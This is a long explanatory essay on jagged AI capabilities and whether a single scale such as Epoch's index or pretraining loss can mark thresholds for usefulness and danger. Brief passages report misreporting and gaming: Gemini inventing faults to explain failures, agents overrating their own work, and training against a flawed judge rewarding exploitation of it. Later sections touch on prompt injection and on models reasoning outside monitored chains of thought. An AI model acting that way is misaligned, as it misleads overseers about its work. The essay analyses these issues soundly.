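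Models are also weaker at tasks that depend on judgement and can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's latest tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes uneven results within the company's own AI research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's agents managed 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of the complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

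*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) describes how the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics before the US midterm elections. In October 2026, 14 per cent of the answers were wrong or outdated, including about one in ten from ChatGPT, one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in three from Claude. These errors suggest uneven capabilities because most adults can find a registration deadline on an official website, which is far easier than solving any FrontierMath problem. The errors alone would not show this, since many voters would also get such questions wrong from memory.

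The cause of the errors is less clear. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface instead of the ordinary website. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers on elections.

These 2026 results come from several models, so they do not show how uneven any single model is. GPT-6 Astra achieved the nearly perfect score on FrontierMath, while Fable 5 had the best rate on freelance work, failing five projects in six. The strongest evidence of jaggedness comes from comparing the same model's performance on different tasks, as the ten-ability profile does for GPT-5 and the Remote Labor Index does across different kinds of project.

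### Weaknesses of the model, its tools or the test

A model may fail because it lacks an ability or because it lacks the tools or access it needs. Changing the tools while keeping the same model can show which. One Useful Thing describes a study in which GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of many medical studies, in two days. The researchers estimated that this would have taken people about 12 years of work. GPT-4.1 was more accurate than human reviewers, but it could not open supplementary files or email authors to ask for unpublished data. These gaps accounted for less than 1 per cent of its errors, but a person still had to fill them. An email account would have removed part of the problem without any change to the model.

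Models' weakness at computer use has more than one cause. OSWorld is the benchmark that showed some of the shortest horizons, and its paper reports that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75 per cent of the failures examined. That suggests poor tools or vision more than poor reasoning. But METR found similarly short horizons on WebArena, where models could read the structure of a page as text, so inaccurate clicking cannot be the whole explanation. In AI Village, better tools might have helped Gemini put the cursor in the right place, but they would not have stopped it from inventing faults to explain why nothing happened.

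The freelance results rose from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent, but the tools and test conditions improved along with the models. For the 2026 models, the Center for AI Safety provided a full desktop with over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours for each project and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. It also added a second agent to criticise the first one's work, because agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 a project and the other two models $50, because the more expensive model needed more money to finish. This was a sensible way to find out what the new models could do, but nobody has measured how much of the rise came from better models and how much from the better tools and more generous conditions.

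Tests can also hide a weakness. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the freelance projects and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators on earlier models. On newer models, it passed far too many projects, including 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's, compared with the 6.3 per cent that people had passed. The judge needed to open and inspect files in professional software, which the models it was judging were bad at. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but a threshold depends on how good a model is, which the judge overstated.

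Benchmarks tend to overstate what AI can do, because they need tasks with clear instructions and results that are easy to check. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that the tasks in the Remote Labor Index and two other tests of professional work are too self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole profession. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at 80 per cent success, time horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times longer than those on real tasks inside OpenAI. The exact ratio is doubtful because it compares a projection with a company's internal records, but METR's own caveats give reason to expect a gap in that direction.

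Memory is the hardest weakness to classify. GPT-5 scored zero for storage because it retained nothing new by itself. A developer can get round this by having the model save notes to a file and read them later. Hendrycks and colleagues designed their tests to measure the ability itself rather than ways of compensating for its absence, which is reasonable for a comparison with the human mind. But an employer, or somebody planning an attack, would only need the notes to work.

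## Why the unevenness arises and whether it will last

Some of AI's best-known weaknesses have disappeared within a year or two, so the remaining ones may disappear too. If they do so before AI becomes very useful or very dangerous, a single scale of capability could mark both thresholds well enough. If they last longer, the scale will mislead people just when they are relying on it. How long a weakness lasts depends largely on its cause.

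### Practice on tasks that a computer can mark

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a problem many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the behaviour behind the high-scoring attempts more likely. In maths and coding, a program can score the attempts by comparing an answer with the known one or running the code to see whether it works, so the model can practise on an enormous scale without a human marker. Willison (2025) quotes a review of 2025 in which Karpathy describes this as the major new stage of training that year. Karpathy adds that models learned from it to break problems into intermediate steps without being shown how.

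In another passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy argues that the best predictor of what AI will do well is whether the result can be verified. To practise a task, a model must be able to start again, make many attempts and receive a reward for the good ones. Business strategy meets none of these conditions, since a company cannot rerun its last five years and may never know whether a different plan would have worked better. Toner also gives the example of choosing children's summer camps. Weighing up dates, reviews and where the children's friends are going takes no great intellect, but a good choice is hard to score.

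Recent progress fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four capability measures, driven by models trained to reason before answering. The gains were concentrated in programming and maths, so progress on tasks that are hard to check may not have sped up. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on checkable rewards may make models' capabilities more uneven, and that more varied pretraining data may make them less so, though they have not tested either idea.

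Training can also leave gaps inside a skill. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, the network had to predict the next board in a series, which required adding up numbers on the current one. It learned only a patchy version of the addition, which accounted for some of its wrong predictions. The network was small and the task artificial, but a large model that learns from final answers could acquire patchy versions of the underlying skills in the same way.

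### Work that does not fit in a prompt

A model can use only the information that reaches it. A codebase is ideal because it is already text. Toner contrasts it with a colleague's job managing research money at Georgetown University. The colleague has to use several awkward websites, follow partly outdated guidance, and know whom to ask for an exception, and those people have to like her enough to help. Someone might build an AI system that could do all this, but Toner expects they would have to start again for the next university.

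Poor memory makes this problem worse. A new employee at Georgetown would learn most of what she needed within a year, but a model that does not retain what it learns on the job would still lack that knowledge. One Useful Thing notes that many AI companies are working on memory and may find it harder than they expect.

Some settings also have adversaries. Nobody is trying to sabotage a scientist who uses AI to analyse her own data, but a model that deals with the public may face prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Military users have enemies who want their systems to fail. The same model may therefore be useful in a laboratory and too risky to deploy elsewhere. This makes AI's usefulness uneven, though the difference lies more in where people can rely on an ability than in the ability itself.

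Other tasks need a body, including some that look purely mental. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts in a machine shop and works out why they don't fit. An experienced colleague advising him by video call would draw on decades of handling equipment, even though the advice would count as cognitive work under the common test of whether it can be done remotely. Robots already do some kinds of materials research that involve mixing powders or liquids and measuring the result, so AI's capabilities in physical science will probably be uneven too.

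### What developers choose to improve

Developers decide which weaknesses to work on, and they concentrate on those that have become obvious obstacles. One Useful Thing calls such a weakness a "reverse salient", a term borrowed from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems, for a single problem that holds back everything around it. Fixing one can improve a whole area of work at once. Maths and image generation were both weaknesses of this kind.

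*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu, 2026) treats training as a limited budget of changes to a network. If most of the budget keeps going to a few abilities, the gains across abilities must differ by at least a certain amount. A bigger budget does not necessarily even out the gains if the training objective stays narrow, but adding an objective for a neglected ability can revive it. Shu derives these results from a mathematical model of training and offers them as predictions for real systems. They suggest that developers could close many gaps if they paid to do so. If so, commercial demand will strongly influence which gaps close first, and an ability that matters mainly for safety research could lag for a long time.

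Developers can also work around a weakness. *2025 in Review* (Breunig, 2025) describes how chatbots turn as many questions as possible into programming problems and write short scripts to answer them. This helps with arithmetic or searching through files. The "trillion dollar question", according to Breunig, is whether the gains in coding can be repeated in qualitative fields, where no script can produce the answer.

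### The case that unevenness will last

Toner argues that AI may keep getting better while remaining bad at important things. She accepts that it could eventually surpass people at most or all tasks, and that it could be very disruptive well before then. She objects to people who extend a trend to its end point and ignore what happens on the way. She compares AI progress to a box of fluid heated from below and cooled from above. The temperature will even out eventually, but hot and cold swirls persist for a long time and matter a good deal to anything inside the box.

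Suppose, with invented dates, that AI becomes able to find dangerous software flaws in 2028, becomes equally good at repairing them in 2030, and surpasses people at everything in 2035. A forecaster who predicted only the last date, even correctly, would miss the two years in which attackers had the advantage. Those two years could also change what follows, because the order in which abilities arrive affects who gains power and how they develop AI next. Toner adds that people will be able to use some abilities on a vast scale while still struggling to use others at all.

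Morris and colleagues also expect the frontier to remain jagged. They point to GPT-3, which in 2020 could learn new language tasks from a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic, despite being very large for its time. AI has since overcome that weakness, so the example is better evidence that size alone does not make a model's abilities even than that any one gap will last. They concede that jaggedness may be temporary, because a sufficiently advanced system might direct its own learning and remove its remaining deficits.

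### The case that the gaps will close

Aschenbrenner's chart extends a line from the smart high schooler to the automated AI researcher. This assumes that models will gain the abilities they lack at one stage by the time they reach the next, and broad progress gives the assumption some support. Epoch AI describes rapid and consistent gains over 12 months in research-level maths, coding, visual understanding and common-sense reasoning. If models had improved only where they were already strong, extending the line would be much harder to defend.

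Some people expect a "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that can do everything a human remote worker can, so that a company could use it without reorganising. Toner thinks something like this may eventually exist, but doubts it will arrive before less complete systems have transformed much else. The writer Tomas Pueyo argues that human ability stays roughly fixed while AI's grows, so AI will eventually exceed us even where it is relatively weak. One Useful Thing replies that some weaknesses, such as memory, may not improve along with other abilities, leaving AI superhuman in many areas but still unable to do some human jobs.

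### Whether AI can repair its own weak spots

Automated AI research could change how quickly the gaps close. The argument is that once AI can do the work of building better AI, it can work on whatever it is still bad at. This assumes that AI becomes good at research while other gaps are still open, and that research with checkable results can close them.

The first assumption looks much more plausible than it did in 2025. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argues that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic and that the acceleration could compound. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) finds no clear bottleneck in the way. Both rely on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

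But research skill is itself uneven. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes interviews in which the company's researchers criticised the agents' judgement and said that the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed had come from people. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. AI learned to carry out research before it could come up with ideas, but the second ability may follow soon.

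The second assumption is weaker. To improve a model's reading of clocks, an AI researcher could generate a million pictures of clocks with known times, train the model on them and measure the result. To improve a model's research judgement, the researcher would first need a way to tell good judgement from bad. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR staff had to score the designs themselves. An automated judge would be faster, but the one the Center for AI Safety built for freelance work gave newer models scores that were far too high. Training a model against that judge would have rewarded the model for exploiting the judge's mistakes.

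An AI researcher would need access to a particular organisation to learn how it works. Physical skills require experience with real equipment or a very good simulation. Better research could reduce how much access and experience a model needs, but some of it would still take time.

Even a large speed-up in research need not make models less jagged. METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic on a general capability index, a single number fitted to scores on many benchmarks, so abilities that benchmarks capture poorly may have sped up less. If AI research made every ability improve twice as fast, a two-year lag between abilities would shrink to one year, but models would also reach the thresholds sooner, in the same order. The objection to a single-axis threshold would weaken only if the extra research helped weak abilities more than strong ones.

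### Which weaknesses closed, and how fast

Models quickly overcame several weaknesses on tasks with a clear right answer. They went from weak to strong at basic maths in about two years. The best score on OSWorld, a test of computer use, rose from 12 to 66 per cent in about a year, against 72 per cent for people (TinyFish, 2026, citing Stanford HAI's index). Those tasks were short, so nearly matching people on them did not mean that a model could take over a morning's work at a computer.

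Checkability does not seem to explain why AI struggles to read analogue clocks. A computer can easily mark the answers, yet the same index gives a model's accuracy as 50.1 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for people. A more likely explanation is that few customers need an AI to read clocks, so developers had little reason to work on it.

Judgement has improved too, though it is harder to say by how much. Newsroom America reports that METR considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. That is fast progress for a task with no answer key. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

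*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes the remaining gaps in more detail. Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable researched, wrote and built a website that he thought would have taken people months, and he found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, the second was a childish game, and some of its confident readings of poems ignored what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but had not found any of them itself.

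Mollick concludes that jaggedness is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. His conclusion reflects one expert's experience with one of the best models, and chatbots still make simple errors, as their wrong answers about voting show. He also asked Fable to start a business, a task similar to the one Claude had failed at in Anthropic's shop. Fable screened 22 ideas and produced a plausible plan to sell early news of local government projects to equipment sales reps. Mollick stopped it before it could accept any money, so the test showed better planning than in 2025 but not whether Fable could run the business.

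AI may have become more uneven over time, improving faster on benchmarks than on real work. Naam calculates that benchmark trends implied a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success by September 2026, which is 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for real work inside OpenAI. He also finds that the internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted. The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because some of the tasks that employees delegated may have been impossible.

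### A higher floor with a wider spread

A model can pass human level at everything and still be very uneven. Suppose a model is one standard deviation below the human average in research judgement and two above it in maths, and its successor is one above in research judgement and six above in maths. The gap between the two abilities has grown from three standard deviations to five, even though the successor is above the human average in both. Anyone who looks for unevenness by checking what ordinary people do better will no longer find it.

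The evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows much more clearly that models improved at their weakest tasks than that their abilities became more even. Models got better at nearly everything researchers measured, including many tasks they had been embarrassingly bad at. TinyFish sees no obvious reduction in jaggedness in Stanford HAI's data. The two-test comparison of Gemini models did show a smaller gap between scores, but when tests have a maximum score, the gap has to shrink as models approach it on both.

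If a model's weakest abilities were strong enough, the remaining unevenness would not matter for some thresholds. A model that outperformed the best experts at every task could do anything for which expert ability is enough, whether useful or dangerous, and nobody would need its full profile to know that. But AI could cross both thresholds well before then, while some of its abilities are still below human level. Morris and colleagues think that highly uneven systems with strengths in the right areas could transform society long before their weakest abilities catch up.

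## The statistical case for one scale of capability

A single scale can work for uneven models as long as their abilities rise together, and benchmark scores are the best evidence that they do. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank AI models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. Benchmarks from the same category, such as maths or coding, agreed a little more closely (0.79), but even those from different categories had a median correlation of 0.68.

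### How much one component explains

Principal component analysis measures how well one number summarises many scores. A chart can show each model as a dot, with its maths score along the bottom and its coding score up the side. If models that are good at maths are also good at coding, the dots form a long, thin cloud that slopes upwards. The first principal component is the line along the length of the cloud, and a model's position on it is a weighted sum of its two scores. The second component runs across the cloud and separates models that are unusually good at coding for their general level from those unusually good at maths.

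With 20 benchmarks the cloud has 20 dimensions, but the method is the same. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, the second is the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If the first component accounts for nearly all the variance, the scores are close to one-dimensional.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied the method to 77 models and eight benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80 per cent of the variance, and the first three explained about 97 per cent. Every benchmark contributed to the first component, so they interpreted it as general capability. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they also accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent on multi-step tasks. But the 77 models were base models,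 which had learned to predict text but had not received the later training that turns them into chatbots. The result therefore predates the large-scale reinforcement learning behind many of the recent gains in maths and coding.

Newer studies also find one dominant component, though its size varies. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75 per cent of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79 per cent for 96 versions of recent models on 12 benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explained only about half. The choice of tests probably accounts for part of the difference, since Epoch AI's set included video, computer use and games. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores. Even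 half is similar to the figure for people, for whom the first component typically explains 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in cognitive test scores.

### What "Claudiness" means

Epoch AI's second component was barely larger than one that random data would produce. It gave positive weight to tests of office work, computer use and a factory-building game, and negative weight to tests of video, visual physics and very hard maths. A high score on this component, "Claudiness", therefore means that a model is good at working as an agent but relatively weak at vision and maths. The five models with the highest scores were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

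The article offers two explanations for the dominance of the first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers improve all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at maths as a result.

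A threshold on a single scale would keep its meaning whatever developers did next if the scale reflects something deep about capability. If the scale instead depends on developers improving everything at once, the threshold would keep its meaning only while they continued to do so.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

To produce its general capability index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI needs a way to compare models that have taken different tests, since nobody gave the newest benchmarks to most old models, and new models get nearly full marks on the old ones. It borrows a method from educational testing, item response theory, which lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

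expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model therefore needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML, but about 13 on ARC-AGI.

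Epoch AI uses only the scores to estimate each model's capability and each test's difficulty and slope, choosing the values that together best reproduce those scores. Models that have taken both an old test and a new one put the two tests on the same scale, because their results show how much harder the new one is. Epoch AI can then compare a model that took only the new test with one that took only the old. The units are arbitrary, so it fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It gives every other model an estimate with a 90 per cent range.

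Difficulty here means difficulty for AI. If all models are bad at something that people find easy, the formula rates that benchmark as hard and may still fit its scores well. A good fit therefore shows only that the models have similar strengths and weaknesses, which may differ from people's.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tested an early version of the index, fitted to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, against METR's time horizons. The index explained 85 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 per cent for the individual benchmarks with enough data to compare. Ho and colleagues nevertheless write that a single number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities, and that they chose one for simplicity.

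*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the formula determines the size of the gaps between models. With a slope of 1, going from 27 to 50 per cent counts as one unit and from 50 to 88 per cent as two. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores equally well and give different gaps, though it would leave the models in much the same order. The order is enough to decide whether a model has passed a threshold. The objection matters more for forecasting when models will reach the threshold, because that depends on how far away it is.

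### From correlation to thresholds

Suppose that two skills have a correlation of 0.9 across models, and that one is easy to test while a threshold depends on the other. If scores on both skills are scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the first principal component explains (1 + 0.9)/2, or 95 per cent, of their combined variance. That seems like a strong reason to use one number.

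But a model's score on the tested skill still leaves much uncertainty about the other. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or 0.44. The 95 per cent range extends 1.96 times as far, about 0.85 standard deviations either side of the best estimate. For a model that scores 2 on the tested skill, the best estimate of the other is 1.8, but it could plausibly be between 0.95 and 2.65.

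If models gain one standard deviation a year, 0.85 standard deviations is about ten months of progress. A forecaster who tracked only the tested skill could therefore predict that the other skill would cross its threshold ten months too early or too late. The assumed pace is plausible because steady progress would produce it in a sample of models released evenly over about three and a half years, if release dates explained all the variation between models.

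| Correlation between two skills | Variance explained by one component | 95% range for the untested skill (standard deviations) | Error in timing, at one standard deviation a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% | ±1.70 | ±20 months |
| 0.73 | 86.5% | ±1.34 | ±16 months |
| 0.90 | 95% | ±0.85 | ±10 months |
| 0.99 | 99.5% | ±0.28 | ±3 months |

An index that averages the two skills has a correlation of 0.97 with each, which cuts the error to about five months. But this works only if someone can test the skill that matters, and a real index spreads its weight over dozens of benchmarks. The ECI's median correlation with the benchmarks in Epoch AI's comparison is 0.90, the same as in the example, and the lowest is 0.46.

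Zhu's study tested this kind of prediction on real scores. It hid four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, one at a time, and predicted the scores on each from the other 11. A simple average of the other scores explained 77 per cent of the variance, with a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations, close to the 0.44 in the example. Using three separate components instead of the average explained 81 per cent and reduced the error to 0.43. If scores rose by one standard deviation a year, that would improve the timing by only about a month, from roughly 11 months either way to 10. The improvement appeared only with linear prediction methods, although these fitted the scores best. Testing the hidden skill directly would probably help much more than analysing the other tests in greater detail.

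### Models of different ages

Benchmark scores correlate with each other partly because newer models are better at almost everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two skills each rise by one unit a year. Individual models vary around each trend with a standard deviation of half a unit, and their deviations on the two skills are unrelated. Among models released evenly over five years, the two skills would have a correlation of about 0.89. Among models released evenly within a single year, it would be 0.25.

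Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, estimated this effect for 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component explained 90 per cent of the variance before he removed the time trend from each benchmark and 77 per cent afterwards. When Zhu made a similar adjustment, the leading factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 75 to 60 per cent, but the sample was too small to be confident that it really fell. Model size can have the same effect as release date. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in an older set of scores largely reflected model size. Adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

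The shared trend also makes it easy for one index to agree with another. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds its own capability scale, which correlates at 0.93 with Epoch AI's index and 0.88 with release date. The paper says that "almost any competent capability measure would pass these checks".

The adjusted figures are still high, so the passage of time does not fully explain the general factor. The adjustment may also be too strict for this purpose. As Zhu points out, removing the trend also removes real progress, and a forecaster who wants to know when two abilities will reach some level has good reason to care that both have been rising. But the trend does not help someone choose between two models released in the same month.

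### Missing tests and targeted training

A correlation between benchmarks covers only the abilities those benchmarks test. Ho and colleagues think their set of benchmarks probably leans towards maths and reasoning, where answers are easy to mark. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* attributes its single factor partly to a flaw in the tests, since many of them measure the same thing. If half the benchmarks in a set are versions of the same exam, one component will explain a lot of the variance even if models differ greatly on other abilities.

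According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch AI had to add 34 to produce a separate Cyber ECI. This is a serious gap because cybersecurity matters for several kinds of danger. Until someone compares the two indexes, a model's general score is only indirect evidence of how well it can hack.

Developers can also break a correlation by training a model for one ability. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. A single-axis threshold would miss such a model. General-purpose models already show milder specialisation. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude did better on software and worse on maths than their general ECI would predict. However, the maths scores of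 Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores. That fits a contingent world, in which a developer can close a gap by working on it, but also a deep one, in which the gap was always small.

Reasoning models may also have weakened the general factor. Krakauer found that the first component across four benchmarks explained 92 per cent of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 per cent among those released after September 2024. The later group contained only four models, so the drop is a reason to repeat the analysis on a larger sample rather than evidence of a lasting change.

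### Why a rough scale may still be worth having

The best reply to these objections is that forecasters have to use something, and the alternatives to a rough scale are often worse. In the worked example, a forecaster who knew nothing about a model's tested skill would have a 95 per cent range of 1.96 standard deviations either way, or almost two years of progress. Knowing the tested skill cuts that to ten months. An index also predicts performance better than release date does. In Zhu's test, the average of the other scores explained 77 per cent of the variance in the hidden benchmarks, compared with 46 per cent for release date and scale.

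A single index also stays useful longer than the benchmarks it is built from. A threshold written as a score on FrontierMath Tier 4 would now be useless for comparing the best models, because they have saturated the test. The ECI can incorporate a harder test on the same scale, provided that enough models have taken both the old and new tests.

More axes would describe models better, but they are difficult to estimate. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, extends Epoch AI's method to four skills: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. It also adds groups of people as test-takers. People and models find different tests hard, so no single scale could rank them all correctly. In August 2026, the best models were above every human group on scientific knowledge, but on the puzzles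 they were probably above only the average person and roughly level with skilled generalists.

The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a single axis did. But only 6 per cent of the possible scores existed, and repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of skills until the researchers added assumptions about how human groups rank and how successive models improve. Even then, four runs out of ten placed the human groups differently from the rest. A single index leaves out more but needs far less data.

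Epoch AI's separate scores for maths and software are a compromise between one axis and several. If a model has a maths ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155, it does as well on maths as a typical model with a general score of 160. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so a gap of that size represents months of progress rather than years. This supports the case for a single scale, at least for two abilities that developers have worked on heavily. But the method forces every domain's scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so it cannot show whether one domain is consistently improving faster than the others.

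How much error is tolerable depends on what the threshold is for. An error of ten months may not matter to a government deciding roughly when to have an inspection system ready. Stopping inside the window between usefulness and danger requires much more precision. Suppose that the useful skill and the dangerous skill each have a correlation of 0.9 with the index. Developers would have to go about ten months past the expected arrival of the useful skill to be confident that it had arrived, and stop about ten months before the expected arrival of the dangerous skill to be equally confident that it had not. A single point on the index could meet both conditions only if the window were at least 20 months wide.

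## A development limit based on text prediction

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree to limit how far they develop their models, based largely on how well the models predict text. Unlike the ECI, this measure needs no benchmarks, because a developer can calculate it from any text the model has not seen. Developers who adopted the proposal would stop at a particular point on one scale, so it is a practical test of a single-axis threshold. Less than two weeks later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that the scale leaves out much of what makes models capable.

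### How to measure text prediction

In its first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. A token is a word or part of a word. The model gives every possible token a probability, and its penalty is small if it gave a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Pretraining loss is the average penalty on text outside the training data:

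loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log₂ *p*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to the *i*th token given the earlier ones. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, equal to 2 to the power of the loss when the logarithms are base 2, as they are here. Lower values are better for both measures.

Suppose two models predict the same four tokens:

| Model | Probabilities given to the correct tokens | Penalties | Loss | Perplexity |
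|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 1/8 | 1, 2, 1, 3 | 1.75 | 3.4 |
| B | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1.25 | 2.4 |

On average, model A's uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens. The sum of a model's penalties is also the number of bits an ideal compression program would need to store the text using that model's predictions. The total is seven bits for A and five for B, so the model that predicts the text better also allows it to be compressed more.

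### Why Pachocki thinks loss tracks intelligence

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI techniques use an intelligence that comes from a single process, training a model to compress a very large body of data. This resembles Epoch AI's "deep" world, where one ability underlies the rest. In his view, modern AI only looks like a collection of separate techniques for separate abilities. If he is right, people could use a measure of compression to anticipate new abilities before anyone has written a test for them.

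To support the argument, OpenAI published scores for 13 models, using code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level of log-perplexity, which is another name for loss:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
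| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Large advances in cybersecurity and maths |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | Breakthroughs on open maths problems |

Pachocki expects more abilities of this importance between 0.70 and 0.68, but he does not know what they will be. He says that soon after OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open maths problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring could keep up.

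He therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone, and would then set the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models check the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Loss has some direct relevance to this kind of safety. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down.

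Even so, the list of abilities describes each level only in hindsight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. A limit at 0.70 would therefore rest on a general expectation that something important will happen soon after that point, not on evidence that a particular danger begins there.

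### How soon models could reach a limit

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. At the faster pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 seven weeks later. At the older pace, going from 0.70 to 0.68 would take about 11 months.

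Developers would have to agree on a limit quickly if the faster pace continued. But the acceleration may be partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries about this and that OpenAI admits its set of test code is small. Mowshowitz himself doubts that an artefact explains the shape of the graph.

Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows how low loss can go. Even a perfect predictor couldn't predict all of a text, so the minimum must be above zero. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 on OpenAI's code would remove half of the avoidable loss if the minimum were 0.60, but four-fifths of it if the minimum were 0.66. Equal reductions in loss could therefore represent very different amounts of progress, which makes it hard to decide how far apart to set successive limits.

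### Limits relative to people

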